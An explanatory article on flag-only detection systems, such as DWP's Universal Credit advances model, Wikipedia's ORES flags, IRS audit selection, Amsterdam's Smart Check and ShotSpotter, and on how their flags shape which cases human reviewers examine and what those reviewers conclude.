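# Flag-only anomaly detectors and their influence on human reviewers

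## What a flag-only system is and where it can affect a decision

A flag-only system is software that marks cases for human attention but takes no action on them itself. The cases may be benefit claims, card payments, tax returns or edits to an encyclopedia. The software scores each case, or checks it against a list of rules, and passes the suspicious ones to a reviewer, who examines them and decides what happens to them. Organisations adopt such systems because they have far too many cases for people to read them all. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studies one that helps volunteers police Wikipedia. It describes the same arrangement in hiring, college admissions and criminal justice, where a prediction marks certain people or actions as likely sources of trouble and a person makes the final decision.

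Full automation differs in that last step. Wikipedia also runs ClueBot NG, a program that removes obvious vandalism without human approval. Many organisations combine the two, letting software decide the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to people. In these combined systems, only the part that ends with a person's decision is flag-only.

Designers build the score in one of two ways. A classifier learns from past cases that someone has labelled good or bad. An anomaly detector in the strict sense learns what ordinary cases look like and scores each new case by how far it departs from them. For instance, Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, trained a small neural network to reproduce legitimate payments and used the size of its error on a new payment as a measure of how unusual that payment was. The reviewer receives a marked case either way, and "flag" here refers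 to a mark from either kind of system.

### One case from start to finish

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance of up to the amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the financial year 2024–25. It uses a machine learning model to look for fraud among the requests. Its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the steps.

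The model is a classifier trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. It uses data from the live claim to compute a score, which is the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score exceeds a threshold, as the legal magazine Counsel explains, the model flags the claim for review. The request then joins a queue for DWP employees, together with a control group of other requests. An employee looks at all the available and relevant information and approves or declines the advance. If DWP declines it, the claimant can appeal or make another request. DWP decides separately on the underlying claim to Universal Credit. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows that the result of the review becomes training data for the model.

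That diagram also contains a step that fits the definition poorly. At the time, DWP paused payment of the benefit while a person reviewed a flagged claim. A flag that stops someone's money affects the case before the reviewer has decided anything. DWP has since ended routine suspensions, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. A smaller version of the problem remains with advances, which are not paid until the review is done. DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives a median delay of one day for requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved, compared with zero for requests that no fraud control picked out.

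Other flagging systems work the same way. A tax authority's audit trigger scores returns and sends the most unusual to an inspector, who decides whether to open an audit. In an example from the European Union's AI Act, a school can use software to compare a teacher's marks with that teacher's earlier pattern and flag departures for a colleague to look into. An AI monitor scans the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) and flags suspicious ones for people to check.

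### The defence that a person decides

Operators tend to answer criticism of these systems by saying that the software only informs, because a person makes the decision. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a DWP spokesperson who, when asked about the advances model, said "Real people always make the final call". DWP gave the same assurance in November 2026 about a trial of an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The most carefully worded version is in a written answer from October 2026, where the department denies using AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

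This defence has considerable merit. A reviewer can weigh evidence that the model never had, and a claimant can appeal against a human decision. Unlike many operators, DWP also takes the precaution of not showing the employee a risk score or whether the model or something else sent the request. The alternative is not obviously kinder. Before DWP had the model and its other data-driven controls, it required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. Targeted checks spare most honest people that appointment.

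Some outside reviewers have been reassured. The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP fraud algorithm on behalf of disabled claimants. It reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that it could not show that the algorithm made any decision about a claim. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into the advances model and closed the matter without further action, as it explains in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The IMA relied partly on classified information, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning in full.

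Reviewers decide only on the cases they see. When no fraud control flags a request for an advance, DWP typically pays it the same day, and DWP describes such requests as approved automatically. "Always a human decision" is therefore true only of the requests that reach an employee. The rest are approved because they were not flagged, without anyone reviewing them. The parliamentary answer similarly depends on the word "directly". The advances model does refer requests to staff, and the answer is consistent with that only if a review differs from an investigation.

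### How often flags are wrong

Whether it matters who gets reviewed depends partly on how good the flags are, and four quantities describe that. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad.

In a hypothetical example, a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% screens 100,000 claims with a base rate of 1%. The figures are convenient but not unrealistic.

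| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The system catches 800 frauds and misses 200. It also flags 4,950 honest claims, so its precision is 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%. About six in seven flags are wrong, despite a false positive rate of only 5%, because that rate is a share of the 99,000 honest claims, which outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1. Precision falls further when bad cases are rarer, as in the simulated payments that Sharma used, where 0.129% were fraudulent.

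Lowering the threshold catches more of the 200 missed frauds but also flags more honest claimants, and raising it does the reverse. The number of flags also has to fit within the review capacity, which is the number of cases reviewers can examine in a given time.

Real operators often cannot fill in such a table. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee in Schofield (2025), *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. It infers the amount of fraud from wider statistics, and for 2024–25 it estimated between nothing and £60 million, or up to 7.5% of the money advanced. Schofield also disclosed that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years. Calculating the model's precision would require dividing that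 number by the total number of requests flagged, but the total is missing because the transparency record withholds the scale on which DWP uses the model.

DWP reports that employees confirm fraud 2.9 times as often among requests the model flags as in a random comparison sample. If that sample is representative of all requests, this ratio is precision divided by the base rate, which would be about 14 in the invented example. A ratio of 2.9 is better than picking at random, but most flags are still false unless fraud is very common. At a base rate of 5%, for example, precision would be 14.5%. DWP also counts a flag as correct when an employee declines the advance, so its measure of the model's accuracy depends on human judgement. If the flag had swayed those judgements, the model would look more accurate than it was, which is one good reason for hiding the score.

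### Splitting a flag's influence in two

Error rates describe the detector but don't measure how much a flag affects the person flagged. To see that effect, it helps to follow a single case with and without a flag.

Let r1 be the chance that someone reviews the case if it carries a flag, and r0 the chance if it does not. Let s1 be the chance that a reviewer who examines the case with a flag imposes a sanction (declines the advance, say), and s0 the chance that a reviewer who examines the same case without one does so. Assume that nobody suffers a sanction without a review. The chance of a sanction is then r1·s1 with a flag and r0·s0 without, and the flag's effect is the difference between them. Adding and subtracting r1·s0 splits that difference into two parts:

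r1·s1 − r0·s0 = (r1 − r0)·s0 + r1·(s1 − s0)

The first term on the right is the selection effect, the part of the flag's influence that comes from changing whether anyone reviews the case. The second is the judgement effect, which comes from changing what the reviewer concludes.

Suppose that reviewers examine 90% of flagged cases (r1 = 0.9) and 10% of unflagged ones (r0 = 0.1), and that the flag raises the chance of a sanction after review from 20% (s0 = 0.20) to 25% (s1 = 0.25). The claimant then faces a 22.5% chance of a sanction with a flag and a 2% chance without one, a total effect of 0.205. Selection accounts for 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 of it and judgement for 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so more than three quarters of the effect comes from which cases reviewers examine. Even if the flag did not affect their judgement (s1 = s0 = 0.20), it would still raise the chance of a sanction from 2% to 18%.

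Part of the total, here 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, arises only because the flag affects both selection and judgement. The formula above assigns that part to judgement, but it could also be assigned to selection, which would then account for 0.20 of the 0.205. The formula therefore gives a more cautious estimate of selection's effect whenever a flag makes both review and sanction more likely.

It also matters that s1 and s0 belong to the same case, because a raw comparison of flagged and unflagged claims mixes up the detector's accuracy with its influence. Reviewers will probably penalise flagged claims more often even if they ignore the flags, because more of the flagged claims are fraudulent. TeBlunthuis and colleagues avoided this problem by using arbitrary thresholds in Wikipedia's flagging software, and found that a flag causes volunteers to undo an edit more often. Since a volunteer has to notice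 an edit before undoing it, their result is best read as the flag's total effect, through both selection and judgement.

In the formula, the defence reduces only the judgement effect. Hiding the score, as DWP does, moves s1 towards s0 but doesn't change the gap between r1 and r0. Foxglove's conclusion that the algorithm it investigated "does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review" is about judgement. The group also writes that a caseworker reviews every case. If that means every claim, r1 equals r0 and the algorithm has no effect by either route. If it means only the claims the algorithm sends on, the selection effect is unchanged.

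In DWP's 2024–25 statistics for the advances model, the disparities between groups differed at the flagging and review stages. The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, and employees then declined flagged requests from both groups about equally often (a ratio of 0.97). Multiplying these ratios shows that a request from a non-UK national was about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged and then refused, and almost all of the gap arose at the flagging stage. The model flagged requests from claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but employees upheld the flags only 0.58 times as often. This reduced the disparity considerably, though the older group was still about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged and then refused. These are group averages, so they do not give r and s for any one claimant. They also do not prove unfairness,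 since more fraud in one group's requests could produce the first pattern, and DWP notes that fraudsters misrepresent who they are.

The formula compares a flagged case with an unflagged one while the system is running, and takes r0, the low chance of reviewing an unflagged case, as given. When every claimant had to attend an appointment before receiving an advance, that chance was close to 1. The flagging system and DWP's other controls allowed it to fall, so the system also affects the outcomes of claims it doesn't flag.

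## Which cases get reviewed, and which are passed over

When reviewers can examine only some of the cases, flags can change outcomes by determining which cases get reviewed, even if they don't affect how reviewers judge them. The invented screening system from earlier flags 5,750 of 100,000 claims, including 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones. If staff have time to review 2,000 claims and pick them at random from all the claims, every claimant has a 2% chance of review and the staff will see about 20 frauds. If they pick at random from the flagged claims instead, they will see about 278. But an honest claimant with a flag then has a 35% chance of review, and the 200 fraudsters the software missed have no chance of it.

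When review capacity is fixed, a flag that moves one claim into review moves another out. Whether that is an improvement depends on how staff would otherwise have chosen, so the fair comparison for a detector is with the process it replaces. Few organisations ever picked cases at random. Without a detector, they rely on tip-offs, habit and visible traits of the people involved, which also lead staff to review some people and pass over others.

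### Edits just above and just below a threshold

Some of the most careful evidence on flags in everyday use comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers watch a list of recent edits and undo, or revert, the damaging ones. A machine learning system named ORES estimates the probability that each edit is damaging. RCFilters, an optional addition to the list, uses these estimates to mark edits yellow ("maybe damaging"), orange ("likely damaging") or red ("very likely damaging"). TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the effect of these marks in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

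They used a method known as regression discontinuity. Suppose that the threshold for a yellow flag is 0.300. An edit that scores 0.299 and one that scores 0.301 are nearly alike in quality, but only the edit at 0.301 carries a flag. The chance of a revert should rise gradually with the score, because worse edits tend to score higher. If it also jumps at exactly 0.300, the likeliest cause is the flag, since nothing else about the edits changes there. In simplified notation, the model that the researchers fitted at each threshold is:

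log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·d + c·d·F + τ·F

p is the probability that someone reverts the edit, and d is the distance of its score from the threshold. F is 1 if the edit has a flag and 0 otherwise, while a lets the revert rate differ between editions. The terms with b and c describe the gradual rise, whose slope may change at the threshold, and τ is the jump.

The analysis covered only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. About 14.2 million edits were that close to the yellow threshold, 2.3 million to the orange and 395,000 to the red. The researchers drew weighted samples from these edits, excluded bot edits, and counted only reverts made within 48 hours by someone other than the original editor. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia, with ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value.

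| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Chance of a revert just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging (red) | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

A yellow flag roughly tripled the chance of a revert, even though RCFilters shows yellow flags only if a volunteer changes the settings. An orange flag nearly doubled the chance. The red flag could not raise it as much, because volunteers already reverted almost three quarters of the edits just below its threshold.

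The method assumes that editors can't steer their scores to just below a threshold, which seems safe because few would know how. It also assumes that nothing but the flag changes at the threshold. This is less certain for red flags, because on some editions bots automatically revert edits that score above the red threshold. Part of the smallest jump may therefore come from these bots rather than from volunteers seeing a flag.

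The estimates also apply only near the thresholds, and they compare flagged with unflagged edits while RCFilters is running. If the flags draw volunteers away from edits just below a threshold, part of the jump comes from neglect of those edits rather than extra scrutiny of flagged ones. Comparing total reverts before and after the launch could have shown how much. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried this, but revert rates varied too much over time for them to detect a change.

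The design also cannot separate the selection effect from the judgement effect, because the data include only reverts. A rise from about 6% to 17% could mean that volunteers looked at three times as many flagged edits and judged them as before, or just as well that they looked at the same number of edits and judged the flagged ones much more harshly. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note in their summary that a flagged edit is more visible and also looks more damaging. Separating the two effects would require a record of which edits each volunteer opened.

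### Flags and the habits they replace

Even before they had flags, Wikipedia's volunteers chose edits to review based partly on who made them. The list of recent edits shows whether an editor has an account or appears only as an internet address, and whether a registered editor has created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Vandals often edit without an account, so volunteers watch unregistered editors closely. They may watch these editors too closely and overlook damage by everyone else.

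Flags reduced the difference between how often volunteers reverted unregistered and registered editors. Just below the yellow threshold, volunteers reverted 13.5% of edits by unregistered editors and 4.6% of edits by registered ones. Just above it, they reverted 19.2% and 14.3%, so the gap shrank from about 9 percentage points to about 5. At the orange threshold, it shrank from 18 points (33.5% against 15.5%) to about 6 (50.2% against 44.5%). The red flag had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors, but far fewer edits score that high.

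TeBlunthuis and colleagues think this happened because volunteers were already checking unregistered editors, so the flags mainly exposed damage by people with accounts. ORES was biased against unregistered editors and overestimated how often their edits were damaging, but it made the outcome more equal because the volunteers' habit it partly replaced was even more biased. However, it did this by raising the revert rate for both groups, and unregistered editors whose edits were flagged were still worse off than those whose edits were not.

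User pages gave the opposite result. Just below the yellow threshold, volunteers reverted 4% of edits by registered editors with a user page and 5.6% of edits by those without one. Just above it, they reverted 7.4% and 18.1%, so the flag widened the gap from less than 2 points to almost 11. At the other two thresholds, the researchers could not detect a difference between the groups. One explanation they offer is that volunteers had never paid much attention to missing user pages, so the flags had little existing bias to correct and instead introduced ORES's bias against editors without pages. They could not test this, and other differences between the groups may be responsible because accounts and user pages are not assigned at random.

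The researchers also looked for signs that flags led volunteers into mistakes. If a third person undoes a revert, the original edit was probably acceptable. Among reverts of unregistered editors, the share that a third person contested was slightly lower just above the orange threshold than just below it (2.81% against 3.08%), and also slightly lower just above the red threshold (2.92% against 3.33%). They found no clear change at the yellow threshold, and none at any threshold for editors without user pages. These results are modest evidence that the flags did not lead volunteers into more mistakes. The evidence would be weaker if seeing a flag made the third person reluctant to object.

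According to TeBlunthuis and colleagues, Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu later replicated much of this work and found that the effect of flags may also depend on the Wikipedia community. The same software can evidently make selection fairer in one respect or community and less fair in another.

### Tax audits and the choice of target

A tax audit can hold up a family's income for months. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, audited only about 0.5% of individual returns for 2014, so a return's chance of an audit depended heavily on how the IRS chose which returns to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines 148 million returns and 780,000 audits from that year and estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

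The estimate is a range because the IRS does not collect data on race. The researchers used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to calculate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They computed the difference in audit rates in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. They used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to check that the errors ran in those directions. The true difference should therefore lie between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points.

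Most of the disparity is among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. About three quarters of these audits began with the Dependent Database, a program that flags returns using rules and risk scores. No examiner reviews its selections before the audits start, although IRS staff handle the audits.

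Being selected for an audit can delay a claimant's refund or cost them the credit even when their return is correct. About two thirds of EITC audits start before the IRS has paid the refund, which it then withholds until the audit is over. About 94% take place by mail, and if a claimant doesn't answer in time, the IRS generally disallows the credit. A person who misses or misunderstands the letter can therefore lose the credit largely because the return was flagged, without an examiner ever finding an error in it.

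Differences in compliance do not fully explain the disparity. Among EITC claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS had conducted for research between 2010 and 2014. Because the IRS had selected these taxpayers at random, the audits included returns that it would not normally have checked. Using the EITC returns in this sample, the researchers simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, keeping the share of claimants audited at its actual level of 1.45%.

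| Rule for choosing EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underreporting, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreporting, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

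The direction of the disparity depends on what the rule is designed to find. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who claim credits they are not eligible for. A model built for that purpose selected Black claimants about 2.6 times as often as others, which is close to the actual pattern. When the researchers made total underreporting the target instead, the disparity reversed. The largest underreported amounts came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the EITC, and those people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often broke the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, which typically involves smaller sums.

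The IRS keeps its selection models secret, so the simulation gives strong but indirect evidence that the choice of target caused the disparity. Changing the target would make audits more expensive, because auditing business income costs more than checking a child's eligibility, but the simulated change also uncovered more unpaid tax. These results describe the selection rules of the 2010s, and the researchers found similar disparities for other years between 2010 and 2018.

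Comparison with the previous process is less helpful for the IRS than for Wikipedia. Older, manual selection of returns might have been worse, but the IRS could keep its software and change its objective. Anyone assessing a detector should therefore also compare it with other detectors the operator could have built.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Before introducing a detector, Amsterdam measured the bias of the process it wanted to replace, which few governments do. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to the city's investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its new system,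 Smart Check, to send fewer people to the investigators and be right about a larger share of them.

Smart Check was a classifier trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

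The city defended the algorithm in an official description, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, which states that it "only advises" on whether an application needs more investigation. One employee would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision. Applications without a flag went to ordinary welfare staff, who could still refer them to the investigators. That option to refer is a safeguard against missed cases that Britain's benefit advances lack.

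Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

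Even the finding about citizenship depends on which errors one counts. The original model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Of those flags, 33% were wrong for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants, so by that measure Dutch applicants fared worse. But among applicants whose applications needed no investigation, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. If the share of applications that need investigation differs between groups, no ordinary detector can make all of these measures equal. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it saw unnecessary investigation as the harm that applicants suffer.

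The city's data scientists then adjusted the weight of past cases in training until the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at nearly the same rate. In 2023 they tried it on almost 1,600 live applications. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigation, although it was meant to send fewer. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was about as good as the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

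A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The published accounts disagree about whether a proper comparison existed. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city unable to compare them. If that is right, Smart Check can only be judged against the caseworkers' earlier work on different applications, and neither account settles whether it did better.

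The training data plausibly explains the rise in investigations. More than half of its cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applications, so the model's scores are too high for the real population. Suppose the scores are accurate for a population in which exactly half the cases are worth investigating. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 lowers them to about 0.096 to 1. The application then has about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, not 56%. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

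Amsterdam ended the experiment in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. It went back to its caseworkers, whose judgements its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a choice. He was right that abandoning a biased detector does not make selection unbiased. But comparing the algorithm with caseworkers does not answer an objection raised by a council of welfare recipients and their representatives. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify running everyone's personal data through an algorithm.

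Other operators have not looked as closely. Rotterdam's use of a fraud algorithm on welfare recipients dates to 2018 (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It suspended the system after journalists tested it and found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

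### Gunshot alerts and the calls that wait

Smart Check and the IRS's software choose from cases that would arrive without them. Some detectors add new cases, which delays the work they did not flag. ShotSpotter, which police departments in more than 150 cities have used, listens for gunfire through a network of sensors and alerts the police, who send officers to the scene.

The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) reports that police in Durham, North Carolina, received 1,447 notifications of gunfire in the area with sensors during a trial. Of these, 57% came only from the sensors, 28% came only from 911 calls, and 15% came from both, so the system more than doubled the number of reports police had to deal with. Some of the extra alerts may have been shootings that nobody reported, which is the main argument for the technology, and others may have been harmless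 noise.

Flagged incidents get a quicker response. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) found that police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, set off and arrived notably faster after an alert than after a 911 call alone. But an officer responding to an alert cannot answer another call. Topper and Ferrazares (2023) report in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* that ShotSpotter alerts sent Chicago officers out about 70 times a day.

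The same economists estimated ShotSpotter's effect on 911 calls by comparing districts as the city introduced the system in one after another. Citywide changes, such as a staff shortage, should show up in districts with and without the sensors, so the comparison helps separate them from the system's effect. A later version of the work, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024), found that the system made dispatch to 911 calls 23% slower and arrival at the scene 13% later, and reduced the probability of an arrest. This can happen even if dispatchers and officers take 911 calls as seriously as before, because the delay comes entirely from competition for officers' time.

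A modest amount of extra work can cause a long delay when people are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time that the server is busy. If u rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the average wait grows by over 40%. These numbers do not carry over to a police force, which has many officers and can put urgent calls first, but waits there also tend to lengthen sharply as spare capacity runs out. The same applies to a fraud team or a hospital ward that adds a detector without adding staff.

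SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, disputes that the system slows responses to other calls. Its *Does ShotSpotter increase response times to other 911 calls?* answers "To the contrary". It cites a finding that alerts cut police and ambulance response times by more than 30%, and another that the system detected gunfire a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. Both findings concern gunfire, so they don't rule out a longer wait for someone who calls about a burglary or a heart attack.

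Chicago switched off its sensors in September 2024, which made it possible to test the effect of removing them. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times to the most urgent emergencies other than gunfire then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, as one would expect if the alerts had been taking officers away from other calls. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the staggered introduction, because staffing or the number of emergencies may have changed at the same time. It also leaves out the shootings that police will miss now that they depend on residents to report gunfire.

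## Where reviewers look once something has been marked

Once a case reaches a reviewer, a flag can still affect the outcome by steering where in the case they look. Many systems mark a particular place, such as a line of code or a shadow on an X-ray. The mark makes that place easier to find, but it can also make the reviewer more likely to miss a problem elsewhere. This judgement effect doesn't require the reviewer to defer to the software. The mark changes what they see, so they can reach a different conclusion even if they weigh all of it fairly.

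Defending these detectors on the grounds that a person makes the decision relies partly on the reviewer noticing what the software missed. DWP's employees do not learn why a request for an advance reached them, so the flag cannot draw their attention to one part of it. The best evidence on attention comes from radiologists and programmers, whose software usually shows exactly where it found something.

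### Cues that hide other targets

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, studied helmet displays that point soldiers towards targets. Sixteen people, half of them military, sat in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on a simulated helmet display pointed to every tank and half of the mines, and it was always right. One trial in ten also included a nuclear device. The device stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and participants were told to report it before anything else, but no arrow pointed to it.

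Participants found mines much faster with an arrow than without one, and about as accurately. But they reported the nuclear device in only 53% of trials where it appeared near a tank, which had an arrow, compared with 72% where it appeared near a soldier, which did not. Accurate arrows therefore seem to have made people miss the more important target more often by leading them so effectively to the less important one.

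The size of this effect may not carry over to other settings. Tanks always had arrows and soldiers never did, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two pictures. The trial also ended once a participant reported a target, so if the arrow led someone quickly to a tank, they had no later chance to notice the device. A reviewer can usually keep a file open.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eye movements during a similar task in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* They asked 47 untrained volunteers to find targets in images full of visual noise. Some volunteers had a simulated aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first of two experiments, the aid improved performance overall, but volunteers with the aid missed unmarked targets more often than those without it missed equivalent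 targets. In the second, the marks were an aid to identifying items rather than locating them, and neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed performance. In both experiments, volunteers with the aid looked at a smaller share of the image.

### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists have known since the 1960s about a related problem, in which a reader who has found one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. They named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first find satisfies the reader, who then stops looking. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

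Early stopping is only one possible cause. A find may also prime the reader to look for similar things, so that a radiologist who has just seen an obvious fracture overlooks a subtle one. Or it may use up attention and memory needed for the rest of the search. In an experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared from the screen once found. A reviewing tool could copy this by hiding each mark after the reviewer has dealt with it.

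Early stopping long had the weakest support, because several experiments found that people spent as much time on images with two targets as on images with one. But total time can be misleading. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, describe a study in which some chest scans had an artificial nodule added. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so the total hardly changed.

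Hollingworth and colleagues measured how long people kept searching after their first find. They hid faint faces in photographs of forests, some easy to spot and some hard. Sixty members of the public and a smaller group of radiologists searched the photographs, spending an average of 30 seconds on each. Both groups found the hard face less often when the picture also contained an easy one, and the effect was largest among the people who stopped soonest after their first find.

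Some of the older evidence may exaggerate the problem. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the common way of calculating the effect can produce one where none exists. A simplified case shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose that a person finds any one target with probability p, and that finding one target has no influence on finding another. With a single target in the image, the success rate is p. With two, the chance that the person finds both, given that they found at least one, is

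p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p)

If p is 80%, this comes to 67%. The calculation alone produces this drop, which could be mistaken for the first find making the second harder. When Becker and colleagues corrected two of their own data sets for bias, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hollingworth and colleagues avoided this particular error by comparing how often people found the same hard face with and without an easy one in the picture.

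In most of this research, people found the first target themselves. They would plausibly also stop searching early if a detector had marked it for them, and a false mark could be especially harmful. A radiologist who accepts a harmless marked shadow as an abnormality may end the search before reaching the cancer.

### Code reviews that start from a machine's list

Programmers often have a colleague review their changes before adding them to a product. A language model can now write a first review for the colleague to edit. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such a draft affects the colleague's own search for problems. They planted 48 problems, from misleading documentation to logic errors, in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Twenty-nine professional developers wrote 72 reviews while software recorded over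 50 hours of their work.

The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could cut, reword or extend. For the rest, the researchers wrote a starting review that listed every planted problem and told the developers that a machine had generated it. This last condition imitated a much better tool than any available at the time.

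| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete list of planted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems the developer kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
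| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but the extra ones tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted problems and 1.6 for the additional ones from GPT-4. GPT-4's review did not help developers find more of the planted problems.

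The automated review affected where developers looked. Those who had it commented on about as many lines as those working alone, but they tended to comment on the same lines as each other. For one program, three developers working alone raised eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned, while three developers with GPT-4's review raised only three such problems. An organisation that adds a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed will therefore gain less if both start from the same marks.

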